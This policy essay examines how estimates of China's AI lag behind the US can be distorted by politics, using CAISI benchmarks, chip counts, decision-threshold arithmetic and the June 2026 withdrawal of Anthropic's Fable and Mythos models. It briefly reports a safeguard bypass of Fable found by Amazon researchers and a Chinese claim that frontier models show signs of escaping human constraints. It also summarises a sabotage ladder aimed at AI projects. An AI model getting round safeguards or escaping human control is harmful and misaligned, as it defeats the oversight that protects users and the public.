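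But because PortBench's tasks are secret, nobody outside CAISI can check whether they are fair, whether they resemble the work American models train for, or whether the scoring is right. V4 Pro did worst on the tests that are hardest for outsiders to inspect, apart from the hacking puzzles. Outsiders must also trust that CAISI committed to its tests before it had results. CAISI could prove this by publishing a dated list of the tests before it starts. Another government could examine the private tasks without making them public.

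*China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article from the German technology news site The Decoder, objects that CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. The article adds that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", but the disagreement between the charts is weak evidence of one, because they use different tests and the difference in units alone could produce different trends.

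Officials could truthfully use the same test scores to claim that China is catching up or falling behind, depending on how they calculate the gap. Suppose an American model improves from 80 to 95 percent on a test, and a Chinese model improves from 60 to 82. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 13. But the American model goes from 4 successes per failure to 19, and the Chinese model from 1.5 to about 4.6, so the ratio between them grows from 2.7 to about 4.2. The gap in months might not have changed at all. Even if a rival always takes eight months to match each American model, the gap in points widens whenever American progress speeds up.

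### Later figures

CAISI's newest published overall result is for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. That implies a lag of about six months, though CAISI did not put it that way. In cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was only about four months old.

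China seems to have gained two months on the United States between May and July, but CAISI also changed its tests in that time. The July benchmarks left out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had been weak, which reduced the number of fields from five to four. CAISI also added ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns software flaws into working attacks. CAISI did not explain why it dropped abstract reasoning or estimate how much the change affected the result. ICD 203 would have required an explanation, but it doesn't bind CAISI.

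A joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute followed on 23 July. It covered only the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and did not estimate its lag in months. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), each model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It never gained full control of the target in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. Its overall cyber score was based on ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was wide. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness.

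Politicians, think tanks and newspapers offer figures too. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cites unnamed experts. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a range in a report translated in *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) on Huxiu, a Chinese business site. Two newspaper articles do not give the gap in months: *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper *China Daily*, and *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), from South Korea's *Electronic Times*.

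| Date in 2026 | Source | Gap between the best Chinese and American models |
|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI, on its own tests | About 8 months |
| May | CAISI, on the tests DeepSeek reported | About 2 months |
| July | CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | About 6 months (implied) |
| August | Khanna | Potentially 3–6 months |
| September | Center for a New American Security, in Huxiu | 3–12 months |
| October | China Daily | About 3 percent, "the lowest on record" |
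| October | 박, citing Artificial Analysis | 3 index points |

Most of these figures could be right at the same time. Converting a gap of three index points into months requires knowing how quickly the index has been rising, and "3 percent" sounds tiny even if closing the gap would take half a year. The think tank's range is the least precise but probably the fairest summary, since it covers both CAISI's results and the politician's.

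The intelligence agencies have been vaguer in public about how far behind China is. ODNI's annual threat assessment of March 2025 judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. On ICD 203's scale, that means a probability of at least 95 percent that the strategy exists, not that it will succeed. A speechwriter could easily misstate the judgment as near-certainty that China will win.

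### Counting chips

Chip output is an important clue to future models, because a developer short of chips can't easily train a bigger one. Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series. Analysts can estimate its output by multiplying the number of silicon wafers a factory processes by the number of chips on each wafer and by the yield, the share of chips that work. Outsiders rarely know the yield. A factory that processes 10,000 wafers a year, with 60 chips on each, makes 180,000 working chips at a yield of 30 percent and 360,000 at 60 percent. Huawei also builds one of its main products, the Ascend 910C, from two pieces of silicon, so an analyst who counts pieces gets twice the total of one who counts finished chips.

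In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That December, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Bloomberg reported that officials weighing the decision had concluded that Huawei could make a few million 910C chips in 2026.

An increase of at least tenfold in six months needs an explanation, even though the two estimates cover different years and Huawei was expanding. It especially needs one because each estimate supported the policy at the time. The low estimate suggested that export controls were working, and the high one suggested that refusing to sell Nvidia's chips would only leave the Chinese market to Huawei.

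Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued against the sales by comparing computing power instead. He estimated that all of Huawei's AI chips would provide only a few percent of the computing power of Nvidia's. Computing power is the better measure for predicting a rival's models because it accounts for how good each chip is. But an estimate of Huawei's output leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented in data centres abroad.

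### Who gains from which number

In the missile-gap dispute, each armed service had a stable interest, so readers could guess the direction of its bias. Bias in AI estimates is harder to predict because the same organisation may want different numbers for different audiences. For example, an American AI company can tell customers that its models are far ahead and tell Congress that any new regulation would let China catch up.

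Chinese developers also have reasons to claim that they are close. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai went public in January, and its market value had risen about tenfold to $65 billion by mid-July. A company that feared tighter export controls, however, might prefer to seem further behind.

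Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, then issued a statement saying China was "nanoseconds" behind. Nvidia can cite China's strength to argue that export controls have failed, while supporters of the controls can cite it to argue for closing loopholes.

Officials also defend their own policies. The Commerce Department runs the export controls and houses CAISI. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, under a headline about "shortcomings and risks", Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that American AI dominated. The tests supported the claim of an American lead, but Lutnick used them to argue against relying on foreign AI at all. CAISI was more measured that November. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking trailed the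 leading American models, but also noted the growing depth of China's AI industry.

Some of the pressure comes through paid campaigns. The political fund Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and promised to oppose policies that would help China gain the lead in AI. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Voters who see its advertisements may come to believe that the race is close without seeing an estimate, and a president may then not welcome an estimate that shows a wide gap.

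Chinese editors make a similar accusation against American experts in the introduction to the translation in Huxiu, where they write that the think tank's security warnings ultimately serve to lobby the American state to suppress China. The think tank did call for government action, including a public risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. But an interested party can still be right, as the Army and Navy were about Soviet missiles.

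### Who decides what the public sees

If officials can choose which test results to release, they can give a misleading picture of a rival's progress without altering any of them. Since April 2026 the administration has gained more control over CAISI's work. It removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about its testing agreements with three companies.

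In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. The order calls for a classified process to measure the cyber skills of advanced models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, pointing out that it had been showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones (Budd, 2026).

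Despite the pause, the evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned that month. In August Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan called for CAISI to study them.

By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more money and influence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British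 counterpart's.

There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI score. But the newest overall figure is for a model released in June, so by December the figure is nearly as old as the lag it implies. Anyone who wants to know the current gap has to rely on companies, newspapers or officials with access to secret tests.

Secret testing has one possible advantage. The National Security Agency belongs to the intelligence community, so if its analysts used the results in a finished assessment, ICD 203 would require them to state their confidence and explain changes, which CAISI doesn't have to do. But with secret testing, the public would lose the chance to check the analysts' work.

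### Moving an estimate without a false statement

Much of what could distort an estimate of Chinese AI happens before anyone starts writing it. Most of the choices below are defensible, so they are hard to police.

| Choice | Makes China look closer | Makes China look further behind |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Public tests that the best models nearly max out | Hard or private tests |
| Chinese model | One that a company may be hiding | The best one already released |
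| American model | One on general sale | The strongest one, even if few people can use it |
| Unit | Percentage points near the top of a scale | Odds of success |
| Test settings | The Chinese developer's preferred instructions | Standard instructions for every model |
| American safeguards | On, so the model refuses some hacking tasks | Off, so testers see its full ability |
| Chips | Number of pieces, with a high assumed yield | Total computing power, with a low assumed yield |
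| Wording | "Could match" | "Has not matched" |

Test settings can noticeably change a score. CAISI used instructions from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without them. CAISI's results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, software tools and limits on how much text a model may process. GLM-5.2 scored about 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24 percent in the joint evaluation two weeks later.

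CAISI used Z.ai's instructions, which helped the Chinese model, and switched off safeguards, which helped the American ones. It explained both choices, which is the main reason to think it was trying to measure ability rather than produce a particular gap.

An official who wanted a particular gap could still find one in the results. One official could truthfully say that China's best model, V4 Pro, performs about as well as one of OpenAI's small, cheap models, since it scored 800 against 749 for GPT-5.4 mini. Another could say, also truthfully, that China's best model beats one of Anthropic's leading models at mathematics. A third could call China ahead on value for money, because V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are competing on measures other than raw capability, partly because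 of constraints on their industry. An accurate estimate of the capability lag alone may therefore miss much of what Beijing is trying to achieve.

### The China AI Power Report Act

Senators Jon Husted, a Republican from Ohio, and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, have proposed the *China AI Power Report Act*. It would require the secretaries of commerce and state to report to Congress on Chinese AI within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and then every year for three years. The two secretaries would consult the director of national intelligence, the defence and energy secretaries and the White House science office.

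The bill lists 16 subjects, including the design and output of Chinese chips, factory yields, memory chips, chipmaking machines, data centres, government funding, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. For the most important Chinese models, the report would have to give benchmark results and the computing power used in training, assess the models' skills in hacking and biology, and judge how far each could automate AI research. It would also compare them with the best American models.

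The report would be public, with a classified annex if necessary. The public part would have to state how many AI chips China's leading producers had made in the past year and how many they were likely to make in the next, except where this would expose secret sources. This is the bill's most useful provision against political pressure, because readers could compare each year's projection with the following year's count and would at least be able to see a tenfold change like the one between June and December 2025. The report would also have to give American or allied figures alongside those for China where possible, which would make it harder to present a large number as alarming in isolation.

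But the bill does not require confidence levels, probabilities or dissents. If the intelligence agencies thought the Commerce Department's chip forecast was double what it should be, the report would not have to mention it. The secretaries would not have to explain why a figure had changed, either. They must draw on existing intelligence products where they can, but they could repeat a judgement without its caveats.

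The Commerce Department would also be evaluating its own work, because the report must assess how well export controls are working and recommend ways to strengthen them. The bill doesn't require the report to consider whether any controls should be loosened, so a secretary who thought some had backfired would have no obvious place to say so.

A yearly report would be slow, because published estimates put Chinese models six to eight months behind American ones. A Chinese model could match the American models described in one edition before the next came out. The bill also directs the secretaries to prioritize technology behind future AI systems, including undisclosed ones. They would have the least evidence about that technology, and they could present a guess about it in the same form as a count of chips.

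## Which drastic actions could rest on an AI estimate, and how sure must it be?

A wrong estimate of how far China lags in AI capability could do great harm if a president used it to justify a drastic action, meaning one that has serious downsides and is hard to reverse. American officials and strategists have proposed or taken several such actions, and each depends on claims that may be false.

| Action | What has to be true | Harm if it is false |
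|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging or striking a rival's AI project | The project will soon give the rival dominance or escape its control, and an attack would stop it | An unprovoked attack, perhaps on a nuclear power |
| Emergency state direction of AI companies | A rival may reach a decisive capability first, and the state would get there faster than the companies | Disrupted companies and an alarmed rival |
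| Less safety testing | The lead is so short that testing would lose it | A dangerous model released for no gain |
| Tighter export controls | The rival would misuse the product and cannot get a substitute | Lost sales and a stronger foreign industry |
| Refusing a pause | The rival would carry on in secret without anyone noticing | A missed chance to end a dangerous race |
| Accepting a pause | Inspectors or spies would catch cheating in time | The rival takes the lead |

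Knowing the capability lag is not enough to decide on any of these actions. Most also require a judgement about what the rival intends or how it would respond, which is harder to test than an AI model.

### Sabotage as deterrence

The best-known proposal for sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country that built superintelligence, or AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore have reason to disable the project before it was finished, and expecting them to do so should deter any country from starting. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,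 after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

They set out a ladder of escalation. Spies first read a laboratory's messages. Insiders or hackers then covertly spoil a training run, which is easy to disguise because such runs often go wrong anyway. Next come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. These are followed by missile strikes, which the three think are probably unnecessary, and then by wider hostilities. Burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it.

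More drastic actions require stronger evidence. Even a weak estimate can justify espionage, which may improve the next estimate. A missile strike requires knowing which building houses the dangerous project and which only runs a chatbot for customers. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was obeying the rules.

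Their scheme still depends heavily on estimates, because a country can expect an attack "if *any* rival believes" its project poses an unacceptable risk. A harmless project that looks alarming is therefore as likely to be attacked as a dangerous one. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires each side to be able both to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it.

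The same paper lists precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's. The German precedent is less encouraging than it looks, since Norwegian commandos wrecked the heavy-water plant in Norway in February 1943, after the Germans had already concluded that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. That mistake did the Allies little harm because they were already at war with Germany, but a similar attack on China in peacetime could start a war.

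*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising overall but warns that it could become unstable. If laboratories learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, only missiles would still threaten them. A government that then received a frightening estimate would have to choose between a military strike and doing nothing.

### State control, testing and pauses

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a government project to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. As Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, the government would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry, to send AI chips to a guarded site in the desert. They object that satellites would easily spot the site and that China would not simply wait for the result. An estimate that China was close behind might justify hurrying,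 but the plan also depends on a second estimate, that China would not act against the project.

The case for less testing depends on how far China trails the United States in AI. Opponents of mandatory tests argue that the tests would slow American companies and let China win. A 30-day test would use up about an eighth of an eight-month lead but half of a two-month one, and CAISI's May 2026 evaluation supported both figures, depending on the benchmarks. Even a short lead would not justify skipping the tests unless falling behind was worse than releasing an unsafe model. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a more than one-in-ten chance of losing control of an AI system. They contrast this with the limit set by Arthur Compton, the physicist who had warned of German bombs in 1943. Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic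 test would ignite the atmosphere.

They also reject a voluntary pause, arguing that armies want the capabilities that would trigger it and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The second objection is about verification, and better inspection could make it false. If that happened, a president would be wrong to keep refusing a pause because of an old estimate that cheating was undetectable.

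### The withdrawal of two American models in June 2026

The clearest recent case of drastic action over AI involved American models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few organisations that defend computer networks. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse.

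Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. President Trump approved the decision, according to Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*.

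The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening.

#### The claim behind the order

In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order by citing a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Freifeld and Shepardson (2026), in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, quote an expert who said the department had never before used its power over emerging technologies in this way. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the letter did not explain what the models would enable those services to do. The order also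 applied to allies as well as adversaries, which made it much broader than the danger Lutnick cited.

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable had also shown how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

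If those results are right, keeping Fable from Chinese intelligence would not have denied Chinese intelligence the ability shown in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in that conclusion, but others also criticized the government's response. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked for the restrictions to end.

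The government's case has some merit. A bypass found within days of release might be the first of several, and harmless results from one attempt do not show that the next attempt would be. Officials may also have had secret evidence. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that the officials would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem instead of dismissing it.

#### Who made the assessment

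Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the offices and contractors that prepared them. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether the department had applied the same standard to other models.

At a House hearing in July, Kessler, the export-control chief, said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said assessments were the job of another part of the department, CAISI. No other department had reviewed the order, and Kessler said none needed to.

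Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That casts some doubt on Kessler's explanation, although strong safeguards can still fail in a way that matters. CAISI could settle the point by publishing what it told Lutnick and when.

The government appears to have published no test results to support the order. It also did not publish the order itself, which became public when Bloomberg obtained it on 16 June. ICD 203 would have required a stated probability and a description of the sources, but it does not bind the Commerce Department.

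#### The reversal

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach forbidden users, and found the safeguards appropriate. He kept the right to change his mind, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a further evaluation of the same risks, and Fable returned the next day.

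Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of what had changed. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That could refer to the filter, the promised access or both.

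Some observers, including Transformer in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, suspected that the June order was part of a feud between the Pentagon and Anthropic and that officials were not seriously frightened by the model. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then declared the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California called that designation "unlawful retaliation" in August (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But a divided appeals court in Washington found the Pentagon's security grounds for excluding Anthropic justified (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

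OpenAI's treatment counts against that theory. Within two weeks of the order, OpenAI agreed at the administration's request to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers, so officials were not worried only about a company they disliked. But OpenAI negotiated before releasing its model, whereas Anthropic lost a product already in use. Without the assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated the two cases differently because of the danger involved or because of which company it was.

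The restrictions may also have helped the rival they were meant to hold back. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, warned that limiting the release and export of American models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing ones. The administration finished a framework for vetting new models in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that even which models it covered was unclear.

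### How sure is sure enough?

A president who waits for certainty will sometimes act too late, but acting on every alarm would do a lot of needless damage. A simple calculation shows how to balance these errors. It uses the probability p that the alarming claim is true, the harm L from failing to act if it is true, and the harm C from acting if it is false. For now, it leaves out any harm from acting when the claim is true.

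The expected cost of doing nothing is then p × L, and the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C. Acting is better when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which happens when

p > C / (C + L).

If wrongful inaction is twice as bad as wrongful action, the threshold for acting is one third. If the two are equally bad, it is one half. If a wrongful attack would be four times as bad as wrongly waiting, the threshold is 80 percent.

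A president deciding whether to take drastic action needs a numerical probability, because "unlikely" on ICD 203's scale covers anything from 20 to 45 percent. If the threshold for action is one third, two analysts could both correctly write "unlikely" when only one of their estimates justifies acting.

The p in the formula must also cover everything the action depends on. Suppose sabotage makes sense only if a Chinese project exists, is close to a dangerous capability, would be used against the United States and has no backup elsewhere. If each condition has a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, an analyst could call each one "likely", but the chance that all four are true is only 24 percent.

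### What pressure does to a warning

Suppose that, before hearing from the agencies, a president reasonably puts the chance of a secret Chinese breakthrough at 20 percent. An honest agency warns of a breakthrough 80 percent of the time when there is one and 20 percent of the time when there is not. An agency under pressure to sound the alarm does so 90 percent of the time when there is a breakthrough and 60 percent of the time when there is not. In 100 such situations, 20 would involve a real breakthrough:

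| | Honest agency | Agency under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 16 | 18 |
| False warnings | 16 | 48 |
| Chance that a warning is correct | 50% | 27% |
| Chance of a breakthrough if there is no warning | 6% | 6% |

The honest warning raises the probability from 20 to 50 percent, well above the one-third threshold for acting. The same warning from the agency under pressure raises it only to about 27 percent, too low to justify acting. Pressure produces two more correct warnings, for a total of 18, but there are now also 48 false ones. Because the correct and false warnings are worded the same way, the president has less reason to believe even the correct ones.

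The damage depends on whether the president knows about the pressure. Suppose each wrong action does 1 unit of harm (C = 1) and each missed breakthrough does 2 (L = 2). A president who acts on an honest agency's warnings acts wrongly 16 times and misses 4 breakthroughs, for a total harm of 24. One who trusts the agency when it is under pressure acts wrongly 48 times and misses 2, for a total of 52. A president who knows about the pressure would do better to ignore the warnings and miss all 20 breakthroughs, for a total of 40, the same as having no agency.

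A president might also discourage warnings after promising that a pause was safe or that selling chips to China did no harm. If analysts then warned only 40 percent of the time when there was a breakthrough and 10 percent of the time when there was not, a warning would still mean a 50 percent chance of a breakthrough. But the chance of a breakthrough when no warning came would rise from 6 to 14 percent, so the absence of a warning would be less reassuring.

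These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how often American agencies raise false alarms about AI. But whatever the real rates are, if pressure increases false warnings proportionally more than correct ones, each warning is less likely to be correct.

### Delay, escalation and the rival's response

A president can often wait for more evidence, but the formula compares only acting now with never acting. Suppose an independent team, as reliable as the honest agency, checks the warning issued under pressure. The probability that the warning is right rises from 27 to 60 percent if the team agrees and falls to about 9 percent if it disagrees. Either result would make the choice much easier, provided the rival would not finish its project in the meantime and the team did not rely on the same bad source.

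The formula also assumes that action works. If sabotage has only a 50 percent chance of stopping a dangerous project, and L is still twice C, the threshold rises from one third to one half. Any cost of attacking a project that really is dangerous raises the threshold further. That cost could be enormous, because a country whose data centre is destroyed may retaliate against other kinds of targets.

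A rival that expects sabotage may hide its laboratories, which makes the next estimate of its progress worse, or hurry to finish before the attack. Rivals also make their own estimates, and under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, one mistaken rival is enough to trigger an attack. If two rivals each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly believing that a harmless project is dangerous, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 36 percent. If pressure on both rivals' agencies raises each one's chance of error to 60 percent, the chance that at least one is wrong rises to 84 percent.

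The values of L and C are also open to political pressure. An adviser who cannot get analysts to raise p can reach the same decision by describing the consequences of inaction as worse. If L is 19 times C, the threshold is 5 percent, so the president should act even when the agencies give no warning. No estimate could then change the decision, and the adviser's choice of 19 is not subject to any analytic standard.

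### Acting on weak evidence

The case for acting early is strongest when waiting would remove the chance to act. If a rival could gain lasting dominance from one AI system, clear proof might arrive only after the system was working. Secrecy also means that weak evidence may be the best available. The Soviet atomic bomb, for example, arrived years before the date American analysts thought most likely. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect one proposed action, covert attacks on training runs, to cause little diplomatic trouble because such attacks leave few signs.

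However, political pressure distorts weak evidence most easily, and the largest American mistakes of this sort, including the missile gap and the invasion of Iraq, came from overestimating a rival or an enemy. A covert attack also has few consequences for the attacker only if it stays secret. If the target discovers it, the attacker has to explain sabotage based on a guess.

The better argument is that the evidence should be stronger when a mistake would do more harm. A warning that is probably wrong can reasonably justify extra spying or a short delay in releasing a model. Anthropic got its models back in 19 days, though its customers and allied governments lost access in the meantime. Nobody can restore a bombed laboratory or the people killed there, so a strike would need much stronger evidence, from sources that had not been under the same political pressure.

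Even good evidence about a rival's capability may not be enough to justify drastic action. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. American officials were right that China was building a bomb, and China tested one in October 1964. The United States did not attack, and the two countries have lived with each other's nuclear weapons for more than sixty years.

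## How would Beijing's estimate of American AI be protected from politics?

China's leaders also have to judge how good American AI is and what Washington means to do with it. If they get this wrong, an honest American estimate will not prevent a crisis. Beijing could sabotage a laboratory or reject a pause because of a threat that American officials know does not exist.

Outsiders know little about how Beijing estimates American AI progress. They have some general scholarship on Chinese intelligence, a large body of official commentary, and the example of Moscow, where leaders misjudged their opponents under one-party rule and later under personal rule.

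### Who reports to China's leaders

Mattis (2012) described China's main intelligence services in *Beyond Spy vs. Spy*, published in the CIA's professional journal. The Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and counter-espionage, the Ministry of Public Security runs the police, and the armed forces have their own intelligence departments. Some research institutes belong to these services, such as the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which is part of the Ministry of State Security. In 2016 Mattis told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the services ultimately answer to the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, and to the Central Military Commission. The minister of state security and a deputy chief of the military's joint staff sit on the party groups that coordinate foreign policy.

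Mattis saw several ways for reports to go wrong. Both civilian ministries probably have most of their staff in provincial and local offices, which answer to local party committees as well as to Beijing. Reports pass through many levels, and Mattis thought it "highly likely" that local procedures and biases influence what reaches the top. Security services that mainly look inward also tend to reinforce leaders' worst fears about foreign powers, particularly the United States. This may matter more now that the Ministry of State Security has become central to Xi Jinping's security policy. According to the China Leadership Monitor, the ministry also monitors domestic dissidents, perhaps because leaders are convinced that foreigners support them.

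Mattis describes nothing like an ombudsman, a recorded dissent or a rival team. Such protections could exist in secret, and the military has reorganised its intelligence departments since he wrote. He thought public sources could reveal only the broad outlines of the system, not how each service checks its information or decides what is important. American agencies have a similar problem. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), another article in the CIA's journal, says that judgments of what Chinese leaders intend usually rest on public information.

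Mattis was writing about intelligence in general, not AI. China's AI developers probably understand American models better than a provincial security office does, since they compete with American developers and, according to Anthropic, have copied from their models on a large scale. But a company seeking government money or chips could exaggerate the American lead, and one that had promised to catch up could understate it.

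### What official outlets publish

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay on AI governance under the byline Qing Yuan. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people did not intend, and that the result might threaten human survival. It also warns that military AI shortens decision time, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. The journal's website republished the passage on risks eleven days later.

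The essay names the United States only once, as one of the developed countries that put individual rights first, and does not estimate how advanced American models are. But it accuses unnamed "individual countries" of treating AI as a security matter to impose repeated rounds of export controls, and of forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. It blames this conduct for a loss of trust that has made it hard for the great powers to assess risks together or agree on limits for military AI. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health.

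The party's main newspaper is blunter about American motives. In June, *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (People's Daily Online, 2026) called ODNI's latest threat assessment "hysterical". The article began with a *Wired* report that a group linked to the political fund Leading the Future was offering influencers about $5,000 a video to promote fear of Chinese AI. It then presented the videos, the ODNI assessment, congressional hearings and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek as one effort to inflate the threat to benefit American industry and strategy.

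The article is right that the fund exists and that American companies gain from alarm about China, but it gives no evidence that the testers at CAISI were working with the people paying for videos. Richard Pipes's panel made a similar mistake in 1976, when it saw a single grand strategy behind the Soviet arsenal.

Neither article shows what Xi's advisers tell him in private. Official outlets write to persuade, and a warning about runaway AI could express real fear, support a case against export controls, or both. Dismissing such statements would be as unsafe as taking them at face value. American analysts treated Soviet warnings of nuclear war in the early 1980s as propaganda, but in 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) concluded that the warnings probably matched what senior Soviet officials were saying in secret.

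### RYAN, the search for a nuclear attack

In May 1981, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and KGB head Yuri Andropov told a conference of KGB officers that the United States was "actively preparing for nuclear war". They announced a programme to detect the attack in advance, called RYAN after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes how the programme worked, using files from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry.

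In February 1983 Moscow sent the KGB's London office a list of twenty tasks, which included checking how much blood was in the blood banks and watching the heads of churches and banks. A later catalogue had 292 warning signs, among them unusual activity in the White House car park and the mass slaughter of cattle. Some of the signs reflected how the Soviet bloc would prepare for war. Others were better suited to a time when countries mobilised slowly than to the missile age. CIA (1997), a study by the agency's historian Benjamin Fischer, traces the warning programme partly to memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941.

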